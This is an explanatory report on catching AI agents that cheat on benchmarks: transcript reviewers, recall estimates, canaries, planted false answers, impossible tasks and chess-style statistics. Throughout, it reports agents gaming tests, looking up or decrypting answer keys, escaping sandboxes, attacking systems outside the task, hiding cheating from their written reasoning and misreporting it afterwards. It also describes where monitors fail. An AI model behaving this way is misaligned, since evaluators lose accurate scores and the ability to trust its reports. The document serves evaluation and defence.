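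CAISI later worked with AISI, METR and others on a general guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It warns that a reviewer model sometimes starts solving the task in the transcript instead of judging it, or reports something that isn't there. Requiring the model to cite the relevant lines helps with invented evidence. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of long transcripts, and splitting the transcript into shorter pieces can help. But a split can separate the download of an outside answer from the moment when the agent uses it, so the pieces need to overlap or a second pass has to connect them.

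The guide's example is an AI reviewer that looks for refusals in hacking tests. It replaced a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which missed many refusals because models phrase them in varied ways. The AI reviewer reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.998 on 400 labelled transcripts. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but a copied answer may look exactly like competent work unless the reviewer notices where it came from.

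*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result on a harder problem. A model received the task description, the agent's transcript and the official outcome, and had to judge whether the agent had exploited the evaluation. It missed 65% of the runs that had and wrongly flagged 62.5% of those that had not, which is worse than random guessing. The model had no records from the host machine and no evidence of how the score was produced. This missing information matters most when an agent tricks the scorer, because the decisive event may happen outside the transcript, whereas a downloaded solution usually shows up in it. Still, the result is a good reason to give reviewers the network log and the intended solution, and to test their accuracy before relying on their judgments.

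In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that using an AI to review transcripts only has one unreliable AI judge another. They argue that spotting a particular behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps. They add that review is cheaper than more runs, because the reviewer processes the transcript only a few times. BenchShield shows that the first claim doesn't hold for every behavior.

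Their own case study had more moderate results. They asked AI reviewers to find faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents, and compared the results with their own manual review. GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks with a precision of 66%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% with a precision of 73%. Both missed few faulty tasks but flagged too many sound ones, which is tolerable if a person reads every flag. An earlier manual review by a team at Amazon agreed with theirs on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so the human labels used to calculate these percentages are also open to dispute.

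The case study also shows that reading logs can raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues judged half of the airline tasks faulty. After they removed those tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An evaluator who searches transcripts only for cheating will correct only the errors that inflate an agent's score.

### Answers that arrive before the work begins

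Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes cases in which the start of a run, or the software around the agent, matters more for detecting copied answers than the agent's work on the task. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks with open internet access, and outside developers submit results to its leaderboard. An agent called ForgeCode starts each run by writing a file of notes for itself. In several runs, it downloaded the solution at this stage and put it in the notes. A reviewer that saw only the later steps would see the agent consult its own file and then solve the task.

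In two other submissions, the developers had supplied the material. Pilot uploaded each task's tests during setup, which its developer described as an accident. OB-1 carried encrypted solutions inside its program, so it did not need to visit any page, and an address search would not have found the solutions.

Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for all passing runs and has an AI reviewer read every one. It planned to publish the reviewer so that developers could check their own runs before submitting. This would make honest mistakes easier to fix, but a dishonest developer could also use the reviewer to practise evading it.

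### How often CAISI and AISI found cheating

CAISI ran its finished reviewer over old logs from a period when agents had internet access, and people confirmed every successful case. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 had passed three runs, and o3 one, by finding a secret string or walkthrough online. It found no such runs from the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models each attempted 498 tasks once, o3 twice passed by looking up newer code. Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes in a project's history, but CAISI found no run in which it had read the accepted fix.

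The 0.1% rate for SWE-bench Verified comes from two cases in 2,490 attempts. Tricking the scorer was a bigger problem on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Hamin and Edelman put the rate there at 4.8% of runs. Look-ups were rare in these logs, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents are better at finding things.

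Agents tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited the tests, but this failed because the scorer restores them before marking. In a more inventive attempt that also failed, o3 tried to make the tests load a newer copy of the library instead of the code it was supposed to fix.

In its July 2026 study of five models on hacking tasks, AISI counted every kind of attempt to cheat. It ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the following rates.

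| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates cover several kinds of attempt, including searching online for a solution, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the evaluation software for the answer, so they can't be used as the base rate of outside answers. The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet and attacked other systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the most. The Claude models more often got around sandbox restrictions. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. AISI's 14.1% and CAISI's 0.1% measure different things on different tasks, so they don't conflict. The order of the models is only partly reliable. With 475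 runs each, the gap between 7.8% and 9.1% is about six runs, which could easily be due to chance.

When the rate of attempts is high, Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how many of the flagged runs passed. If nearly all of them failed, the cheating has not raised the score by much. If they passed more often than other runs, the evaluator can compute a risk ratio, which is the pass rate of flagged runs divided by that of the other runs. For example, if 30 of 40 flagged runs passed and 480 of 960 others did, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.50, or 1.5. That alone doesn't show that cheating caused the extra passes, because agents may look for answers more often on particular kinds of task. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment.

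AISI's study also tested two possible shortcuts for searching. The simpler one is to ask the model afterwards whether it did anything suspicious. Models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

The other shortcut is to search the model's written reasoning. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 controls when it reasons in writing, and that in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote nothing about the action involved. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

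A search of the reasoning can also flag runs in which the model didn't cheat. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating, then go ahead in some cases and hold back in others. A search for the word "cheating" would flag both. The reasoning is most useful for interpreting an action the reviewer has already found in the tool calls.

AISI revised its AI monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. This check is reasonable, but it probably underestimates how much the monitor misses. People tend to find the obvious cases first, and a monitor that catches all of those may still miss subtler copying.

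### Estimating how much the search missed

Reading the flagged runs gives a detector's precision. Estimating its recall also requires reading a random sample of the runs it did not flag.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for those that bear on a lawsuit. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a paper on software for such searches, uses the term elusion for the share of relevant documents among those that the search left out. For agent runs, elusion is the share of unflagged runs that contain an outside answer. A random sample gives an estimate of it, and the rest is arithmetic:

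missed runs ≈ (outside answers in the sample ÷ sample size) × number of unflagged runs

recall ≈ confirmed flagged runs ÷ (confirmed flagged runs + missed runs)

In the invented example from earlier, 59 of the 1,000 runs were flagged, 40 of them correctly, and 941 were not. The evaluator reads 200 of the 941, chosen at random, and finds outside answers in 2. That 1% rate suggests about 9 missed runs among the 941. Estimated recall is therefore 40 ÷ (40 + 9), or 82%, close to the true 80%.

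The estimate came this close by luck. Finding 2 in 200 is compatible with anywhere from 2 to about 30 missed runs, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines several ways to calculate such a range, which evaluators should report alongside recall.

The range of possible recall is far wider when the behavior is rare. Suppose a search of 10,000 runs confirms 10 outside answers, and the evaluator then reads 300 of the 9,990 unflagged runs and finds no more. The search could still have missed about 100, which would put recall at 9%. Even if the evaluator read 2,400 unflagged runs and found none, the search could still have missed about 11, which would put recall just under 50%.

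*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises sellers of legal search software for implying that the "margin of error" they advertise applies to recall. They quote a margin of 5% for a sample of 385 documents and 2% for a sample of 2,400, but these margins apply to simpler quantities, such as the share of all documents that are relevant. Recall depends only on the relevant documents, and a sample may contain very few of them. If one run in a thousand in a log has an outside answer, a sample of 385 runs will usually contain none.

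An evaluator can learn much more from the same number of transcripts by narrowing down where a missed answer could be. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broad check, such as one that flags any internet use, and then labelling the flagged runs by hand. Failed runs can wait, since they did not inflate the score. Suppose that, of the 9,990 unflagged runs, only 600 both passed and reached anything other than the package server. The evaluator reads 300 of these, as many as before, and finds no outside answer. At most about 4 are then likely to remain among the 600, and recall for passing runs that used the network is at least 10 ÷ 14, or 71%.

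This works only if the broad check misses almost nothing. The gateway log has to be complete, the package server must not carry the answer, and answers left on the agent's own machine need a separate search. Reading a few of the runs outside the 600 also helps test the assumption that they contain no copied answers.

An evaluator who can't narrow the search so sharply can compromise by sampling some runs more heavily than others. Runs that passed in unusually few steps are worth sampling more, because the agent may have found a shortcut, and so are runs on which the AI reviewers disagreed. If the evaluator reads half of the short runs and a tenth of the rest, the estimate will be distorted unless each outside answer found in the short runs counts as 2 and each one found in the rest counts as 10.

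Researchers have no settled rule for how many runs to read. Dubois and colleagues list this as an open question and used a quarter of their data for the refusal reviewer. In an earlier study of 6,390 hacking transcripts, UK AISI acknowledged that its manual review did not sample transcripts in a way that could put a statistical limit on how common a feature was.

The people who read the sample should not know which runs the detector flagged, or they may look less carefully at the ones it didn't flag. Mixing the runs in random order hides this from them. The runs must also be different from those used to write the reviewer's criteria, because a reviewer will do well on cases that shaped its instructions. Even careful readers will miss copying that the records don't show. For example, if an agent got its answer through a developer's search service that returns no page text, the reader will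 probably mark the run as honest, and the estimated recall will be too high.

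## Planting marked answers and unsolvable tasks

A transcript may not reveal that an agent copied an answer, so an evaluator can set a trap that exposes copying in what the agent retrieves or submits. The trap can be a unique marker string in the benchmark's files, a false answer placed where only a cheating agent would use it, or a task that no agent can pass honestly.

### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary, is a unique code that a benchmark's developers put in its files. BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, was an early benchmark to use canaries and has one in each task, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Developers introduced canaries to address the problem of models training on test questions. *BetterBench* (2024) explains that a model's developer can use them to filter test questions out of scraped web pages, and a benchmark's developer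 can use them to find out who trained on the questions anyway.

During a run, the evaluator can search every tool result for the string. A match is strong evidence that the agent retrieved a benchmark file, because few other pages would contain the string. It doesn't show that the file held the answer or that the agent used it. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that the agent didn't find benchmark material, since a student who copies a question to a flashcard site will probably leave the string out. Some benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, never had a string, according to *Excess Separability* (2026). *BetterBench* accepts encrypted test files as an alternative, but Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp during a run and decrypted its answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

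If the string appears in the agent's own writing but in no tool result, the model may have memorised it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, puts the same 28-character token in its public repository and on its private questions. A model that reproduces the token may have trained on the repository. If its developer never had access to the repository, the private questions have probably leaked. A different token in each place would work better, because it is hard to show that a developer never crawled a public site. The benchmark also checks for near matches, in case a model gets a character wrong. The cutoff for a near match needs to be strict, because 22 of the 28 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", which a model could guess.

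A string that is the same in every file can't show which copy an agent found. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search services, gave each test page its own unguessable codes, sometimes five at different depths, and asked the service to quote one. A correct reply proves that the service read that part of that page. The researchers' web server also logged each request, so they didn't depend on the service's records. In an ordinary benchmark task, though, an agent has no reason to repeat a code, so the evaluator has to put the mark in the answer the agent is looking for.

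### False answers and the arithmetic of coincidence

Suppose a question has ten options, the correct one is C, and the evaluator plants a page that gives the answer as G. An agent that submits G may have copied it or may have made an honest mistake. If an honest agent errs half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong options, the chance that it picks G is

0.5 × 1/9 ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%.

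One match is therefore weak evidence. The probability of matching all three of three independent questions by chance is 1 in 5,832. This result depends heavily on the assumptions and on how many answers the evaluator planted.

| Honest agent | Chance of matching one planted answer | Three matches out of three | At least three out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs half the time, errors spread evenly | 5.6% | 1 in 5,832 | 1.5% |
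| Always errs, errors spread evenly | 11.1% | 1 in 729 | 9% |
| Errs half the time, half its errors land on the planted option | 25% | 1 in 64 | 47% |

If an evaluator plants ten answers and reports only the three that matched, the evidence looks about ninety times stronger than it is. Under the assumptions in the top row, five of the ten answers must match to bring the probability down to about 1 in 10,000.

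The bottom row shows what happens when the planted answer is a natural mistake. Suppose a question asks for the date one month after 31 January 2023. Careless code rolls "31 February" over to 3 March, so many honest agents that get the question wrong will answer 3 March. Planting that date would incriminate those honest agents. Planting 19 February would be safer because hardly any agents would reach it by accident. The calculation also fails if the errors are not independent. One misunderstanding can produce several wrong answers, and some models tend to pick a particular option letter when unsure. Even a probability of 1 in 5,832 will produce about one false match in 6,000 honest runs.

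The evaluator can deal with natural mistakes by drawing each planted answer at random. If every wrong option is equally likely to be the planted one, an honest agent's chance of a match is its error rate divided by nine, whatever mistakes it tends to make. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, prove a similar result for planted answers drawn from all K options. The number of matches for an honest model then follows a binomial distribution with a chance of 1/K per plant:

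P(at least k matches out of n) = Σ (n choose i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n.

Cheng and colleagues designed their test to catch models that had trained on test data, but the formula applies equally to an agent that looks the answer up. On ten-option questions, a test with a single planted answer would falsely flag 10% of clean models, and two of the five clean models they tested matched it. With eight planted answers, no clean model matched more than one, and every model that had trained on the data matched at least seven. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator keeps whichever answers are drawn at random. Replacing a drawn wrong answer with a more tempting one makes clean models more likely to match it through ordinary mistakes.

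A convincing set of matches with the planted answers proves more than a marker string does, because it shows that the submission depended on the planted source. The trap mostly catches agents that needed the help and will miss many that could solve the task themselves, since those agents may notice that the planted answer is wrong and ignore it.

An honest agent can also take a planted answer if the evaluator puts it in the wrong place. *AgentLSD* (2026) plants false clues in security tasks to see how far they mislead agents. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), an AI security agent called ARTEX found fake secrets on the systems it was attacking, and in 30 of 110 runs it reported one as a genuine finding. Finding secrets was ARTEX's job, so those reports were mistakes, not cheating. A planted secret string in a hacking test should therefore be placed outside the target, for example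 on a page plainly labelled as a solution to the test.

### Two teachers who planted false solutions

Garret Merriam, a philosopher at Sacramento State University, found an old final exam on Quizlet and had the site remove it. Merriam then uploaded a version with wrong answers, most of them obviously wrong to anyone who had followed the course. The next final shared 45 five-option questions with the planted version. Daily Nous' *Am I the unethical one?* (2023) reports that 40 of the 96 students matched at least 19 of the planted answers, and one student matched 40.

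Merriam put the chance of 19 coincidental matches at about 1 in 100. That figure fits a one-in-four chance of a match on each question, as if an honest student got every question wrong. For a student who answered 60% correctly and spread the errors evenly, the chance would be roughly 1 in 50 million. An honest student who knew some of the material was therefore much less likely to reach the threshold than Merriam's figure implies. About two thirds of the 40 students confessed. When Daily Nous published the story, the others had not replied or still said they were innocent, and Merriam was willing to believe one student who was right at the threshold. Merriam called a zero on the exam the minimum penalty.

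A trap at Princeton in 2020 produced weaker evidence. A teaching assistant in a linear algebra course posted a wrong solution to a homework problem on Slader, a homework-help site, and cited an irrelevant theorem in it. The Daily Princetonian's *Math TA posted false solution online to catch students* (2020) reported at least 21 suspected students, 17 of whom the instructors had flagged only for that problem. The course allowed students to work together, so some may have got the answer from a friend without visiting Slader. The site removed the posts after a student asked about them, and the disciplinary cases were still open when the article appeared.

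The same uncertainty arises when agents can leave messages or files for each other, as they did in AISI's and OpenAI's tests in July 2026. A match then shows that the planted answer reached the run, but not that this agent looked for it.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, they altered one expected value, so a test requiring f(2) to equal 4 might require 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. In their strictest instructions, they told agents to follow the specification and to stop and explain if a test was faulty, so they counted every pass as cheating. For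 the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that both the accepted repair and the unrepaired code failed the altered tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote special cases for them or created objects that compared as equal to anything. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, switching from loose to strict instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. Letting agents give up by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention also cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

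Newer models still do this, at very different rates. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so their results can't be used to rank the companies. Researchers also use the ImpossibleBench tasks to study how cheating spreads. The most extensive of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), used 20,111 agents.

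All these figures measure how often agents exploit tests, not how often they look up answers. ImpossibleBench would miss an agent that only looked up answers, because the accepted repair it downloaded would fail the altered test, and the benchmark counts failed runs as honest.

To catch look-ups, the scorer must accept only an answer that the agent could not have worked out. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles of this kind. The agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye. There are about 1,000, but the checker accepts only an eight-digit number planted in files outside the puzzle. An agent would not reach that number by miscounting, and a random guess would succeed about once in 90 million tries, so an agent that submits it almost certainly got it from the files. Seven of the nine models cheated in at least 80% of these puzzles, although that includes agents that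 broke the rules by counting with code.

Phan and colleagues criticise obviously impossible tasks because an agent may reasonably conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it. They reran another researcher's chess test, in which an agent could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When they instead asked it to show its ability against "other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted the program fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. With only twenty games per condition, the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but the cheating rate on impossible tasks does not estimate the base rate on ordinary ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses a milder prediction task whose data contain no pattern to learn. An honest agent can finish it by reporting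 that there is no pattern.

Unsolvable tasks are also useful for testing a detector, because the evaluator knows it should flag every pass. The AI reviewers that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. These figures don't measure recall on outside answers, since a reviewer that recognises a rigged test may still overlook a copied repair. The evaluator should exclude unsolvable tasks from the agent's score and, given what happened with ExploitGym's accidental ones, run them under tight containment.

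### Watermarks in the questions

A benchmark's developer can also hide a mark in the wording of the questions. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, had a language model rewrite each question. At every position, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary forms a "green list", and the model favours words on that list. The questions still read normally, but a model trained on them picks up some of the bias.

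To test a model, the developer feeds it the questions and counts how many of its next-word predictions are on the green list. If the model never trained on the questions, about half its predictions should be green. If 550 of 1,000 were green, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 1,000. Sander and colleagues detected contamination at that level of confidence in a small model, where it had raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by only 5%.

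The watermark test can't detect answers that an agent finds online during a run, because it checks for traces that training leaves in the model, and reading a page leaves no such traces. More recent work, such as *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), also tests for signs of training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that no remedy aimed at training works against answers acquired during a run, so evaluators have to check for them run by run.

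*Ward* (2024) comes closest to a useful watermark. It detects whether a system that answers from retrieved documents is drawing on a particular watermarked collection, because the watermark's statistical pattern passes from the documents into the system's replies. A similar test might show that a research agent's long report relied on watermarked solutions, even if the developer released no transcript. The test can't work on a date, an option letter or a secret string, because detecting the pattern requires a fair amount of text. An evaluator who has the transcript can search it for the solution instead.

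### Objections to planting answers

A false answer on a public site can mislead people who have nothing to do with the test. A student revising on Quizlet might learn it, and a programmer might paste a planted fix into real software. A later model might also train on the page and give the planted answer from memory, which would look as if it had looked the answer up during the test.

The best option is to plant the answer only in a private search index. The evaluator runs the agent's search service and mixes a few planted pages into the real results, so nobody else sees them. Each run can use a newly generated answer, which the agent can't have memorized. This method can't catch an agent that uses a different search service, and it measures whether agents use planted answers, not how many real leaks they find. Another option is a page that offers an answer but doesn't give one. The Markup's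 *A Network of Fake Test Answer Sites Is Trying to Incriminate Students* (2022) reports that Honorlock, a company that monitors online exams, appears to run sites with a "show answer" button that displays no answer while the site records the visitor's activity. Such a page doesn't give readers false information, but a visit proves only that someone looked for the answer.

Critics also called Honorlock's and Merriam's traps unfair to the people they caught. Sarah Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, called Honorlock's sites "entrapment". Merriam replied that nobody had encouraged the students to cheat, and Plagiarism Today's *Did a Professor Entrap His Students?* agrees that honest students had no reason to look for the key. Neither reply fully answers the philosopher Douglas Portmore's comment that fewer students would have cheated if Merriam had left the old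 exam offline. A trap for agents might likewise cause some of the cheating it is meant to measure. Phan and colleagues partly address this by not penalising an agent for coming across a clue. In most of their tasks, an agent counts as cheating only if it goes on to open the forbidden material.

Traps also become known. A computer science student found about a dozen of Honorlock's sites by looking for shared code and repeated questions. An evaluator can replace planted answers often and keep them out of published transcripts. Portmore suggested announcing that false answers exist without saying where. There is some evidence that such a warning would reduce cheating. In Ghosh's baseline, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. When Ghosh added one sentence to the prompt, such as "This session is recorded," it cheated on between 1 and 8. Its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed.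 A warning is therefore useful to an evaluator who wants scores less affected by cheating, but not to one who wants to measure how agents behave without a warning.

A model may also behave well because it suspects a trap. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the CheatBench runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the other runs. The comparison can't isolate the effect of suspicion, because agents that look for shortcuts are also more likely to find the bait and remark on it. It also can't identify agents that became suspicious without saying so. ARTEX's reports suggest that spotting one trap gives limited protection against the next. In five of the ten runs where ARTEX described some item as a decoy, it still reported a planted value as genuine.

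## How chess detects engine help from the moves alone

An agent that avoids every trap and leaves nothing suspicious in its transcript may still do better than it should. Chess organisers have long faced a similar problem. A player who gets moves from a hidden phone often leaves no evidence except the moves, so organisers try to infer the help from how well the player played.

Chess suits this approach unusually well. Chess programs, called engines, are so much stronger than any person that the moves they rank highest can serve as an answer key. Nearly every tournament player has a rating calculated from past results, from about 1,400 for a modest club player to about 2,800 for the world's best. Using these ratings and databases that record the moves of millions of games, researchers can measure how often people at each rating play the engine's top move.

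FIDE, the International Chess Federation, relies on a method that Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed with Guy Haworth of the University of Reading. One of their first uses for it was to test whether ratings had inflated over the previous forty years. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) did this by rating players on the quality of their moves instead of their results.

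### From a position to a probability

An engine first examines a position to a fixed depth and gives each legal move a value, measured in pawns. The model then uses the amount each move loses compared with the best one, scaled so that a given loss counts for less when one side is already far ahead. Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, reflects how small a difference between moves the player can notice, and a lower value means a sharper eye. Consistency, c, reflects how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. In one form of the model, the probability of choosing move i is

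p_i = p_0^exp((δ_i ÷ s)^c),

where p_0 is the probability of the best move and δ_i is the scaled loss from playing move i. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and this determines p_0.

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves: the best move, one that loses 0.1 pawns and one that loses 0.5. With invented values of s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the model gives them probabilities of 66%, 32% and 2%. For a weaker player with s = 0.3, the probabilities are 55%, 34% and 11%. The weaker player still finds the best move more than half the time but makes the half-pawn mistake about five times as often.

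Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to large sets of tournament games by players of known rating. A player's rating can therefore be converted into values of s and c, which give a probability for every legal move in any position.

The analyst can also run the procedure in reverse, finding the s and c that best fit one player's moves and then looking up the rating at which players typically have those values. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, calls the result an Intrinsic Performance Rating. Its main advantage is sample size, since a professional may play only 50 games in a year, but at 30 moves a game that is 1,500 decisions. Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan had already argued that a rating inferred from moves is in principle more accurate than one based on results. In a cheating case, the rating also shows how large the anomaly is, for example that a player rated 2,300 played like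 one rated 2,700.

### From 165 matches to a z-score

To test a player, the analyst adds up the probabilities of the engine's first choice over all the positions and compares the total with the number of times the player chose it:

z = (M − Σp) ÷ √(Σp(1 − p)),

where M is the number of matches and p is the probability of a match in each position. The bottom line is the standard deviation, so z counts how many standard deviations the player is above expectation.

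Suppose the model predicts that a player will match the engine in 55% of 250 positions, or 137.5 times. If the probability is the same in each position, the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.55 × 0.45), or 7.9. The player matches the engine 165 times, so z = (165 − 137.5) ÷ 7.9, or about 3.5. An honest player would match the engine at least this often about once in 4,300 tries.

That result depends heavily on the player's expected agreement with the engine. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives 39% for a player rated 1,400 and 61% for one rated 2,800. If one of the world's best players had the same 165 matches with the engine, z would be only 1.6.

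An outdated rating can therefore make an honest player look guilty. On Regan's figures, 200 rating points correspond to roughly 3 percentage points of agreement with the engine. A fast-improving teenager whose rating is 200 points too low would match the engine about 8 more times than expected in 250 positions, enough to raise z by 1. Analysing more games reduces the effect of luck but increases the effect of the rating error, which would raise z by 2 over 1,000 positions.

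Easy positions can do the same. If a player's games contained many forced moves, the correct expected rate might be 60% instead of 55%, and z would fall from 3.5 to 1.9. The formula also treats each move as independent, so it overstates z if good decisions tend to cluster.

A player who copied every move from an engine would stand out within about two games. If the model predicts 27.5 matches in 50 positions, matching all 50 gives a z-score of 6.4. A player who consults an engine for only a few moves is much harder to catch.

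FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) list three tests. One counts how often a player's moves match the engine's first choice, another also counts moves that the engine values equally, and the third measures the average scaled loss. Regan's model combines them into a single z-score.

### Honest outliers in a large field

Regan uses a quick screening test and a slow full test. Screening compares each player with broad averages for their rating and can cover a tournament within an hour of the last game. Its scores are scaled like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 65 corresponds to a z of 3. The full test takes hours per game because it calculates the results expected in the particular positions the player faced. Regan considers only the full test suitable for a statistical judgment. It most often finds that the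 positions were easier than usual, which can bring a player who scored above 65 in screening back into the normal range.

Screening also avoids two mistakes people make when they check an opponent's games at home. An engine's top choice can change as it searches, and a suspicious player may count a match if the opponent's move was the top choice at any point. They may also pick out a stretch of moves because it matches. Regan's software runs the engine for a fixed amount of search and by default counts every move from move 9 to move 60.

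The table shows how many honest players would reach various z-scores by luck, assuming that the bell curve holds.

| z-score | Chance for an honest player | Expected among 100,000 honest players | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 | FIDE's minimum when there is other evidence |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 135 | Screening score of 65 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,600 | 3 | Screening score of 70 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1 | FIDE's online threshold |
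| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | FIDE's over-the-board threshold |

A z-score of 4 is rare for any one honest player, but screening 100,000 honest players should produce about three of them. According to Regan, FIDE events with prizes produce nearly that many player results a year. In 2023, his screening test gave a player rated in the 1,400s a score of 75, equivalent to a z-score of 5, even though the player had earned only four points in nine games. At 100,000 results a year, luck alone should produce such a score about once in 35 years. Unless this player was cheating despite the poor result, the test probably produces extreme scores more often than the bell curve predicts.

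The chance that a high score means cheating also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, and between 1% and 2% cheat online. Suppose a test wrongly flags one honest player in 1,000 and catches every cheater. In a group of 10,000 players, it would flag about ten honest players in either setting, along with one or two cheaters in person or 100 to 200 online.

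### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's current rules have applied since 18 November 2024. When there is no other evidence, FIDE requires a z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board. If it brings a case against a player above the threshold, it presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut this. Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved so far.

FIDE calculates that a score of 4.25 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play online, towards the high end of the 99% to 99.9% confidence that it thinks the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) would require. Dividing a 1% base rate by the 1 in 94,000 chance that a fair player scores that high gives roughly the same figure, but only if every cheat scores above 4.25. If only one cheat in ten does, the odds fall to about 94 to 1. Over the board, Regan's base rates and a threshold of 5.00 give odds between 350 and 700 to 1.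 These would fall to between 35 and 70 to 1, which is below 99% confidence, if only one cheat in ten scored above the threshold.

FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.50 or higher as support when there is other evidence, such as video, the opinions of grandmasters and other specialists, physical and observational evidence, and the circumstances of the case. About 620 in 100,000 honest players would reach 2.50, so most of the proof has to come from the other evidence. A phone found in a player's shoe is independent of the moves, but a grandmaster's opinion that the moves look inhuman is much less independent because the z-score is calculated from the same moves.

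FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if its only basis is that a player performed above their rating. It also keeps investigations confidential until they end and can punish people who make reckless accusations.

### How Chess.com and Lichess add other evidence

Chess websites can record more than the moves, including how long a player takes over each one and when the player leaves the game's browser window. People usually recapture a piece at once and think longer about a hard decision, while somebody relaying moves from an engine may take about the same time over both.

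Chess.com keeps its detection system secret so that cheats can't study it. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* describes over 100 factors drawn from the games, along with behaviour and account data, and reports that about 85% of account closures need no human review. Korley gives a figure of 90% in *Titled Review Process Explained*.

Players with titles such as grandmaster are reviewed more carefully, since they can play very well without cheating. Chess.com has eight analysts for these cases. Some argue for closing the account and others against it, and the site closes it only if they all vote that the evidence is conclusive. Korley says discussions of the most prominent cases take 30 to 60 minutes each.

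Lichess, a free site run by a charity, publishes its source code. Its cheat-detection tool, Irwin, is a neural network that takes as input a chess engine's assessment of each move, the time the player took and whether the browser window lost focus. Irwin can refer suspects to human moderators.

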